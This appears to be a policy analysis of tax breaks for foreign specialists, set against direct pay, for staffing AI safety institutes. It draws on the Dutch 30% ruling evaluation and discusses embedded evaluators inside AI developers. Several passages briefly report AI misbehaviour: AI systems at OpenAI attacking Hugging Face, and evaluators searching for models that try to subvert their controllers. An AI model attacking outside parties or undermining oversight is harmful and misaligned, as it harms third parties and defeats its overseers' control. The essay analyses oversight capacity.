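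An institute could find out which of these losses were happening by asking each new employee where she worked before, what other offers she had and whether the tax break changed her decision. People may overstate the effect of a benefit they want to keep, so the institute would learn more by also asking her former employer whether it had filled her old job.

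## What each additional worker costs the state

The state's cost per additional worker depends mostly on the ratio of claimants who would have come anyway to claimants who came because of the tax break.

### The calculation step by step

Suppose N eligible workers live in a country, each earning w, and the government cuts their average tax rate from t0 to t1. With a migration elasticity of e, the number of workers becomes

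N × ((1 − t1) / (1 − t0))^e

The fraction is the new net-of-tax rate divided by the old one. Before the cut, the government collected N × w × t0 from these workers. Afterwards it collects the new number of workers × w × t1. The cost per additional worker is the fall in revenue divided by the number of additional workers.

If a country with a flat 40% income tax exempts 30% of pay, the effective rate falls to 28%. Among 100 workers earning €120,000, each then keeps €86,400 instead of €72,000, or 20% more. The government collects €33,600 from each worker instead of €48,000, which came to €4.8 million in all before the exemption.

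Timm and colleagues published a range of elasticities for the Dutch 30% ruling, the lowest of which is 1.6. At that elasticity, the number of workers grows by a factor of 1.2^1.6, or about 1.34. So 34 more people come, revenue falls to about €4.5 million, and each additional worker costs the state roughly €9,000 a year. The cost per additional worker is very different at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Similar to estimates for | Additional workers | Tax revenue | Cost of each additional worker, per year |
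|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Workers in their home country | 4 | €3.5m | €354,000 |
| 0.7 | Foreign inventors in Denmark | 14 | €3.8m | €72,000 |
| 1.6 | Migrants to the Netherlands (Timm and colleagues, lowest) | 34 | €4.5m | €9,000 |
| 2.7 | Migrants to the Netherlands (Timm and colleagues, highest) | 64 | €5.5m | None (a gain of €11,000) |

The government gives up €14,400 in tax on each of the original 100 workers, a total of €1.44 million, and collects €33,600 from each newcomer. It needs 43 newcomers to break even, which requires an elasticity of almost 2. If only four come, the government gives up €360,000 per newcomer, before counting the tax they pay.

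The first row applies to an exemption that covers everyone in an occupation, since most of the people who claim it already live in the country. At Akcigit and colleagues' domestic elasticity of 0.37 for top British inventors, a government would pay about €173,000 a year for each specialist it kept, compared with about €2.6 million at their average of 0.03.

The same reasoning gives the tax rate that raises the most money, 1/(1 + e). When the rate t rises by one percentage point, the government collects 1/t percent more from each worker but loses e/(1 − t) percent of the workers. These effects cancel out at the revenue-maximizing rate. At an elasticity of 1.6, that rate is 38%, so a cut from 40% to 28% goes well below it and loses money. At 2.7, it is 27%, so the same cut lands almost exactly on it. A government that wants specialists more than revenue can reasonably go lower, but it should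 know how much revenue it is giving up.

### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that employers leave pay unchanged. Kleven and colleagues found that the pay of highly paid foreigners in Denmark fell by 5% to 10% after the tax cut. If pay in the example fell by 5% and the same number of people came, the government would collect €31,920 from each worker, and the cost of each additional worker at an elasticity of 1.6 would rise from €9,000 to about €15,600. The cost would be a little lower than that because employers would pay tax on some of what they saved.

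The example also counts only income tax, which makes the tax break look more expensive than it is. Workers spend most of their take-home pay, and the government collects VAT and other taxes on what they buy. At an elasticity of 1.6, the scheme would break even if these taxes recovered about 7% of the workers' take-home pay, which seems likely in a country with a standard VAT rate of 21%. Workers who stay after the tax break ends also start paying the full rate. But the example also leaves out the cost of the schools, roads and hospitals that newcomers use.

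The assumption most likely to fail for AI safety is that the elasticity stays the same however many people have already come. The formula multiplies the number of workers already in the country, so a country with ten times as many specialists attracts ten times as many additional ones from the same tax cut. But the number of people elsewhere who might move doesn't grow in proportion. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in the 2025 count. If 20 of them were foreigners working in Britain, an elasticity of 1.6 would bring about seven more, or 1% of the rest. If 200 were, it would bring 68, or one in six of the rest. An elasticity measured when few people used a scheme can therefore badly overstate the effect of a larger scheme.

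A tax cut first attracts the people who are easiest to persuade. A second cut has to attract those who turned down the first, so it may bring fewer people for the same money.

### What the Dutch government's evaluation found

The most thorough official attempt at this calculation is the research bureau SEO's evaluation of the 30% ruling for the Dutch finance ministry. About 110,000 people used the ruling in 2022, and it cost around €1 billion in lost tax. Even so, according to *Kunde, kosten en keuzes* (Bijlsma, Stäbler and colleagues, 2024), between 2016 and 2022 the ruling brought in an average of €128.5 million more per year than it cost.

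The estimate comes from a 2019 reform that cut the tax break from eight years to five. It compares arrivals on salaries above the qualifying threshold with arrivals on salaries too low to qualify. Among people earning 50% to 100% more than the threshold, the reform reduced arrivals by 19.6%, with a margin of error from about 9% to 31%. The reform removed about 38% of the tax break's value, so each 1% cut in value reduced arrivals by about 0.52%. If that ratio held for larger cuts, abolishing the eight-year tax break would have reduced arrivals by 52%.

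The equivalent figure for the five-year version is 40%. Both calculations assume that people behave in the same way, but fewer people come because of the smaller scheme. Applying the first figure to the five-year version would have overstated its effect, which is an example of the take-up problem.

Bijlsma and colleagues' comparison of their elasticity of 0.52 with the higher elasticities of 1 to 2 in other research is misleading, because theirs measures the response to the value of the tax break and the others measure the response to the net-of-tax rate. If 40% of arrivals came because of the ruling, there were 67 additional workers for every 100 who would have come anyway. At the tax rates in the example above, which the evaluation also uses, that implies a migration elasticity of about 2.8, slightly above the top of the range that Timm and colleagues published.

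The revenue estimate depends heavily on this response. At the lower end of the range, the ruling lost money every year, about €500 million in total. At the upper end, it gained €3.1 billion.

Three choices in the method also affect the estimates, in different directions. Bijlsma and colleagues count every user's tax relief as a cost, including that of people who came because of the ruling. Those people would have paid no Dutch tax without it, so their relief isn't lost revenue. Counting only the relief of people who would have come anyway raises the average gain from €128.5 million to roughly €520 million a year and makes even the lower estimate positive.

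The second choice may make the ruling look better than it is. The 19.6% fall comes from one salary band. For everyone earning up to twice the threshold, the fall was 15.5%, and for those within 10% of the threshold it was too small to distinguish from zero. The evaluation applies 19.6% to everyone, on the assumption that people on still higher salaries probably respond more. At 15.5%, about 30% of the people using a five-year tax break would be additional, almost exactly the break-even share from the formula above.

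The third choice was to apply a flat tax rate of 40%, close to the average tax burden in the Netherlands. The exempt 30% is the top slice of a salary, which the Dutch system taxes more heavily than the rest for people on high pay, so their relief cost more than the flat rate implies. The ruling probably came somewhere near paying for itself, but the evaluation can't establish the exact figure.

### What the government changed afterwards

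Both houses of the Dutch parliament asked for the evaluation a year early so that the government could reconsider the planned cuts from 30% to 20% and then 10% before they took effect. Bijlsma and colleagues expected the cuts to reduce arrivals by 10% to 15%. *Evaluation of the 30% ruling* (2024), by the tax firm Meijburg, gives a higher range of 15% to 20%, which was also reported in the news.

The evaluation is inconsistent about how the steps would affect revenue. According to its summary, they would cost more than they raise, and Meijburg repeats this. But the detailed calculation for people arriving in 2022 shows the opposite. The full 30% exemption loses €25.9 million a year on them, while the stepped version gains €47.3 million and attracts about 6,100 fewer people. On those figures, keeping the full exemption costs roughly €12,000 a year for each additional person it attracts.

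This result also depends on how the evaluation counts relief. If only relief given to people who would have come anyway counts as a cost, the state gains about €129 million a year from the full exemption and about €118 million from the stepped one. Revenue then differs little between the two, and the full exemption brings more people.

The evaluation's advice against the steps had stronger support. Users reported that the extra costs of living abroad did not fall over time, although the exemption had been reduced on the assumption that they would. Many users would also have switched to claiming their actual expenses once the exemption fell to 10%, and employers and the tax authority would have had to process the receipts.

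The government then replaced the steps with the flat 27% rate. Van Oostenbruggen, the state secretary for finance, later told parliament that the evaluation had led to changes in the scheme. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reports that the salary threshold will also rise and that the 2026 tax package adds no further restrictions. Cutting the rate from 30% to 27% removes a tenth of the tax break's value, so by the evaluation's estimate, arrivals should fall by about 4%.

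Frequent changes to the scheme also create administrative work and uncertainty. When the evaluation appeared in 2024, the Dutch tax authority had more staff handling objections to the 2019 shortening than running the scheme. Some employees were facing their third change since arriving, and nearly everyone interviewed for the evaluation criticised government policy as unpredictable and saw this as a risk for businesses.

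The Netherlands has also started to pay for researchers directly. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Mind the gap* that the first international scientists have arrived under a new "tulip" fund for top thinkers, while some economists worry about a fall in highly skilled migration since 2023. The fund selects its recipients, so it doesn't have to pay for everyone above a salary threshold.

### Why a tax break for a public evaluator is a pay rise

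In the Dutch example, each additional worker brings the government €33,600 a year because a private employer pays her salary. But the state pays the salaries of AISI's recruits, so their taxes only return some of the state's own money.

An AISI recruit from abroad on £110,000 would gain £15,200 a year from a 30% exemption. AISI could give her the same take-home pay by raising her salary by £33,000, to £143,000. The Treasury would get £17,800 of that back in income tax and National Insurance, so the state would be £15,200 worse off either way. For a state employee, the exemption therefore costs the state as much as an equivalent pay rise, but the money comes out of general tax revenue instead of her employer's budget.

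This changes the cost of an additional recruit. Suppose again that AISI would hire 20 people a year from abroad without the exemption and has money for more posts. The exemption gives those 20 people £304,000 a year in total. If it attracts three more, as the elasticity for Danish inventors implies, each of the three costs the state £87,600 in take-home pay plus about £101,000, a third of the relief for the original 20. That is about £189,000 a year, excluding pensions.

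A researcher on £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's London range, takes home £149,600. If the inventors' elasticity is right, the state could hire three more people at that salary for less than it would cost to attract three with an exemption. If the Dutch elasticities are right, the exemption would attract seven to thirteen people at £111,000 to £131,000 each, which is cheaper than hiring them directly. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for AI safety researchers. AISI would also struggle to pay three new hires £260,000 each without raising the pay of existing staff.

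An exemption is most useful where a law stops the employer from paying more. The American testing centre cannot pay salaries above $197,200, and a 30% exemption from federal income tax would be worth about $14,200 a year to someone on that salary. However, bonuses can already raise total pay to $250,600. A recruit who received the full amount would keep about $37,000 of the extra money after federal tax, more than twice the value of the exemption. The centre would do better to use bonuses first, if it has the budget. Raising the salary limit and creating an exemption would both need an act of Congress, and raising the limit would be simpler.

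Britain has less need of an exemption because the technical allowance already lets it pay staff more than its ordinary pay rules permit. UK AISI's base pay is fixed within each grade, and even the lowest grade has an allowance of at least £25,150. The top two grades have the same base pay, so a promotion between them raises only the allowance.

A ministry might still prefer tax relief because its cost doesn't appear in the institute's budget, so a cut to that budget wouldn't affect it. But few people check a cost that appears in no budget. A five-year exemption written into law may also look safer to a recruit than an allowance that managers could freeze, although the Dutch record suggests she shouldn't rely on it too much.

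### What the same money could buy directly

The main advantage of an allowance is that AISI can choose who gets it. An exemption goes to all 23 recruits in the example and costs about £350,000 a year. If AISI could identify the three who would otherwise turn down the job and raise only their pay, the same increase in take-home pay would cost the state £45,600 a year. AISI couldn't identify them perfectly, and candidates who knew about the extra money would hold out for it. But even if AISI paid the allowance to half of its recruits, it would cost half as much as the exemption.

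HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. If this were spread over four years, for illustration, it would come to £30 million a year. A tenth of that, £3 million, would pay for a £33,000 rise for about 90 technical staff, whether British or foreign, or for 23 new posts at £110,000 with pensions.

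A tax break can't create new posts. AISI had no technical vacancies in November, so its most immediate limit may have been the number of jobs it could offer. The extra money should ease that limit, and a shortage of suitable candidates could then become the problem. An exemption would make more sense in that case than it does now.

Other parts of the government will be recruiting some of the same people. The package also includes £100 million for a laboratory that will apply AI to detecting biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. Romer's argument about research spending implies that some of this money could go to higher pay for the same specialists unless the government also pays to train new ones,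 for example through fellowships.

Governments can also bring in outside experts for short periods, which is sometimes called surge hiring. The state pays for the weeks it needs, and the expert keeps her job and her shares. For someone who earns £260,000 a year, three months would cost £65,000 in salary. That is expensive, but it could suit an urgent test of a new model or a crisis in which only a few people know the system well.

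A tax exemption would not remove the legal limits and delays that currently make it hard for American agencies to bring in outside experts. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost, but they can't do this with companies, where much of the expertise is. They can also appoint outside consultants, but not to do work that regular employees already do. Even the faster routes usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. One proposed solution is a reserve corps of experts who would get their clearances in advance and train together.

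Short appointments can't replace permanent staff, however. An evaluator on loan from a developer might have to test her own employer's model, or a competitor's. She would also return to the developer knowing the institute's methods. An institute needs enough permanent staff to judge whether the borrowed experts are right.

### The objection from colleagues on the same pay

With an exemption for new arrivals, a British evaluator on £110,000 would pay £15,200 a year more tax than a newly arrived foreign colleague on the same salary. She could qualify only by leaving the country for a few years and coming back, when the government wants evaluators to stay.

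Supporters of such schemes reply that foreigners have costs their colleagues don't, such as flights home, temporary housing and school fees. The Dutch exemption was originally meant to cover these costs. But when Bijlsma and colleagues surveyed about 7,000 users, 91% reported extra costs of less than 30% of their pay. The users had no reason to understate their costs, so this is fairly strong evidence that the exemption was too generous as compensation. A 2017 evaluation found higher costs, but it took some of them from outside data instead of asking users. In any case, the argument supports reimbursing actual expenses, which would cost much less.

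A better reply is that the colleague may gain too. If the tax break attracts enough taxpayers who would not otherwise have come, the government has more to spend on everyone. In the example, that requires an elasticity of about 2. The argument holds for companies' staff if the Dutch estimates are right, but not for public evaluators, because the state pays their salaries. Someone defending the exemption at AISI would have to argue that the additional evaluators make the country safer, and that the British evaluator benefits from that as much as anyone.

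Supporters can also point out that another country paid for newcomers' education. A British evaluator has received perhaps twenty years of publicly funded schooling, and on this view her higher tax repays some of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to foreign nurses and bus drivers, whom the schemes exclude.

The technical allowance could also cause resentment. At the grade where a technical recruit earns £110,000, base pay is £61,620, so a colleague on the same grade without the allowance would earn little more than half as much. But the allowance would probably cause less resentment than an exemption, because most workplaces accept that scarce skills bring higher pay and the allowance doesn't depend on where someone lived before.

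People outside the workplace may also complain about fairness. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee forwarded a letter from political groups in the Amsterdam region, who objected that users of the 30% ruling had an unfair advantage in the housing market. In its draft reply, *Beantwoording brief vanuit de vaste commissie voor Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening*, the finance ministry promises to keep monitoring the effect and to consider measures if necessary. By a very rough estimate in the SEO evaluation, people who came because of the ruling raised Amsterdam rents by 0.9% and house prices by 1.8% in 2022, when both rose by about 11%. A few dozen AI evaluators would have no noticeable effect on London's housing market.

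The effect on lower-paid workers is harder to see. Teles and Brogueira de Sousa studied it with an economic model and judged preferential tax schemes negatively overall. In the model, skilled immigrants make the existing population better off, and low-skilled workers receive most of this gain, which economists call the immigration surplus. But the schemes can also lead skilled residents to leave, because every country taxes newcomers more lightly than its own residents, and the loss from their leaving may be larger than the gain.

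The OECD counts at least 24 member countries with such relief, which suggests that the world is already close to the case where, in the model, income shifts from low-skilled to high-skilled workers. One more scheme for a hundred specialists would add very little to the problem, but supporters of a scheme for any other small, valuable profession could make the same argument.

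## Effects on where frontier AI is developed

A tax break meant to staff a public institute could also influence where companies build frontier models. Developers hire from the same pool as the institute and pay more. If every highly paid AI worker can claim the tax break, most of the money will go to developers' recruits. If the tax break draws enough researchers to one city, developers may open or enlarge offices there to hire them.

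### Who would claim a broad tax break

Suppose Britain exempted 30% of the pay of every AI specialist arriving from abroad from income tax, and that 100 would have come each year anyway. Of these, 10 would join AISI, earning £110,000 each, and 90 would join developers, earning £260,000 each. Relief for those 100 people would cost £3.3 million a year, and the AISI recruits would get less than 5% of it. If specialists responded with the elasticity of 0.7 that Akcigit and colleagues found for foreign inventors in Denmark, the exemption would bring 14 more people to the developers and one or two more to AISI.

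The 90 to 10 split is only an illustration, but developers would still get most of the relief if AISI hired three times as many people. Developers could also assign the extra staff to any work, including making models more powerful.

Fourteen researchers a year would add little to the headcount of a company with thousands of staff, but they could determine where it opens its next office, because developers sometimes build an office around a few people. OpenAI set up its Zurich office in late 2024 around three researchers hired from Google DeepMind's team there. All three left for Meta the following summer, which suggests that such an office does little to tie a developer to a country.

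### Why researchers gather in a few cities

The ten largest American clusters hold 69% of the country's inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors to find out whether clustering makes them more productive. When inventors moved to a city with more inventors in their field, they produced more and better patents.

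Working in a larger cluster modestly raises an inventor's output. The elasticity of her patents with respect to the size of her cluster is about 0.07, so doubling the cluster raises her output by about 5%. Moving to a city with a tenth as many people in her field would lower it by about 15%. Moretti calculated that if every American city had the same number of inventors in each field, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents.

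He also studied Rochester, New York, where the decline of Kodak, the city's main employer, halved the local cluster after 1996. Inventors there who had no connection to Kodak or photography became about 21% less productive than inventors in other cities. That is more than four times the drop predicted by an elasticity of 0.07, perhaps because Kodak's decline cost the city much more than inventors. The Rochester figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a few dozen researchers arriving or leaving.

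Placing a researcher in a smaller cluster can cost a developer about as much as a tax break is worth. If her work is worth the £260,000 the developer pays her, a 15% loss of output costs it about £39,000 a year, slightly more than the £35,100 the British exemption would save her. If her work is worth several times her pay, as developers' bidding for top researchers suggests, the exemption covers only a small part of the loss.

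The same elasticity is a government's best reason to subsidise developers' recruits. If a tax break added 50 researchers to a cluster of 500, the original 500 would each produce about 0.7% more, which is like gaining three more people, a small return on 50 tax breaks. These estimates come from patents filed before 2008, whereas AI researchers patent little and collaborate online much more than inventors did then.

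### Computing power, money and export rules

Developing frontier models takes large amounts of computing power as well as researchers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had identified, and China 15%. Its list covered only a minority of the world's clusters, so the shares are rough. Notable models were almost as concentrated. Stanford HAI's 2025 index counted 40 from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones.

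However, a team in London can run its experiments on chips in Iowa, so a tax break on wages could move the team without changing where models are trained.

The tax saving would also be very small beside what developers spend. Exempting 30% of pay from income tax for 200 researchers earning £260,000 each would cost Britain about £7 million a year. Meta spent $57 billion on research and development last year, or more than that amount every hour and a half. A company choosing where to put a large data centre cares about electricity, land and how long the grid connection will take, and an income tax exemption for its researchers improves none of these.

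Export rules can outweigh the effects of tax incentives. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and no Chinese tax break for researchers could replace the missing hardware. Britain can buy the chips, but the companies that design them and most of the companies that use them at scale are American, so a US government decision could change what researchers in Britain have to work with.

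At most, a wage tax break could plausibly shift some research teams between cities where developers already have offices. London, where Google DeepMind has its main office, is the obvious candidate in Europe.

### What a government gains from having developers nearby

People who welcome developers' offices argue that the offices give a government expertise. AISI says on its website that its leadership has experience at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and that its technical staff come from industry, universities and nonprofits. An institute in a country with no developers would have to persuade all such people to move there.

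A local office should also give a government some power over the company, because the government can inspect premises, summon managers and enforce judgments against a business with staff and property in the country. But a developer with hundreds of well-paid employees can threaten to move them, and ministers who had used public money to attract those jobs would find it awkward to pass a law that drove them away.

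The claim that presence brings access to models is weaker. AISI tests unreleased models from companies in California, so it didn't need their headquarters in Britain to get access. That access has often been brief. The blogger miclchen records in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before Anthropic launched it in September 2025. Longer tests would depend on the developer's willingness or on a law, and neither follows from the developer having an office in the country.

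Opponents fear that subsidising developers widens the race to build more powerful systems. If several governments pay for frontier researchers, each gains a national industry to protect, and tax competition makes the subsidies hard to withdraw. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. A broad tax break introduced in 2027 would therefore be oddly timed, because it would help developers hire faster.

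The other worry is that the regulator comes to depend on the firms it tests for information and for its staff's next jobs. This is more likely when their staff live in the same city. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. That is a harsh standard for a field of roughly 1,100 people, most of whom were bound to know one another, but a tax break that drew more of them to one city would probably make the problem worse.

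### Whether safety research speeds up AI

A country that attracted only safety researchers might still add to frontier development through their work. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, and it became one of the techniques behind ChatGPT.

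Critics conclude that safety work of this kind shortened the time available to solve harder problems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, replied in 2023 that it had little effect on the pace of progress because companies would soon have fixed the same faults in their models anyway. He also thought researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study the difficult cases. Both sides rely on a guess about what developers would have done otherwise, which nobody can check.

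The objection has less force against evaluation, since a test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't improve the model. But evaluators learn things that would help a rival developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

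An evaluator who has seen that evidence is therefore worth more to a competitor than one would expect from her salary. If she moved to a national institute, her confidentiality agreement would stop her from using much of what she knew, but it would be hard to stop her from using some of it at another developer.

### Evaluators who work inside the developers

Evaluation jobs are starting to move into developers' offices. Supporters argue that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version, the one outside evaluators usually receive. A dangerous model may also do damage inside the company before its release.

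In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that such teams hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

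OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months within OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the people and systems that control them. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks, but without employee-level access, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each person, decides on requests for further access, and does not let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

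Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

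Even so, the terms have improved in one respect. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, can state publicly whether OpenAI's removals affected its conclusions, and will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The location of these posts is a problem for a government that wants a national workforce. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, across the bay from METR's office in Berkeley. A British tax break could not place an evaluator in a Californian training team. She could probably keep her British tax residence during a placement of a few months, but a posting of a year or more might end it, and she would then lose the tax break.

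A government could ask developers to place embedded evaluators in their local offices, and could make this a condition of tax relief for the companies' recruits. The UK could try this in London, where Google DeepMind partly builds its frontier models. But the government would then be paying for access that it could require by law. Illinois has passed such a law, which from January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

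Laws like this will create many more evaluation jobs, mostly private ones. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year. AISI's budget was £66 million (about $86 million) a year before the government announced the extra £120 million in October. Some of the private money will pay for software and computing power, but even a quarter of the total would exceed AISI's old budget.

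These employers would compete with AISI for the same evaluators. A tax break that also covered private evaluators would partly subsidise a service developers already pay for.

Who pays the evaluators also affects how far a government can rely on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each developer, so that companies no longer choose their own. If that worked, public money could go to whichever organisation did the job well, wherever its staff lived, and the case for a national tax break would weaken.

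### Whether the number of staff will remain the limit

All the calculations so far assume that more evaluation requires more evaluators. AI may be making this less true, and the best evidence for that comes from METR's time inside Anthropic.

METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Its staff guess that AI's help explains about 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the central estimate is based on a combined benchmark score, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

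Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would mean each researcher gets much more than twice as much done. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work put in, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

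Her answer depends heavily on the figure she starts with. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, algorithms must be improving 1.8 times as fast. Researchers then need to do a little over three times as much work, before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which fits her estimate, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey on automation provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people judge such gains badly.

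Faster coding also has limits. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all share his view, discusses the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. In that case, if a researcher spends half her time writing code and the rest deciding what to try and interpreting results, instant code at most doubles her output. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

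Evaluators have the same AI tools, so their work should speed up too, but probably by less. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. AI did much of the data analysis, while people held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, negotiated over what they could publish, and judged evidence that, in METR's words, often had "multiple plausible interpretations". These tasks are hard to automate, partly because the public would have little reason to trust a developer's AI to decide whether the developer was safe.

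If half of an evaluator's work becomes ten times faster and the other half stays the same, each test takes 55% as long as before. If developers also release new models twice as often, a public institute needs 10% more staff to keep up. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, each test takes 19% as long, and the institute can test twice as many models with fewer than half its staff. The need for staff therefore depends on how much of the work only people can do, and nobody has measured that for a public institute.

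Automation would also change what an institute has to buy. An evaluator who directs dozens of AI agents needs a lot of computing power and access to strong models. METR gets model access and free usage from the developers it assesses, but a public institute would do better not to depend on those companies. AISI has priority access to a British computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which a tax break on wages could not enlarge.

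A tax break also works slowly. Parliament has to pass it, the tax office has to write the rules, and recruits need time to hear of it and move. In Italy the effect became sizable only after about four years. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she treats as naive, has AI overtaking human researchers entirely within one year. Even if that is wrong by several years, many people attracted by a 2027 law would start work after AI had changed the jobs the law was meant to fill.
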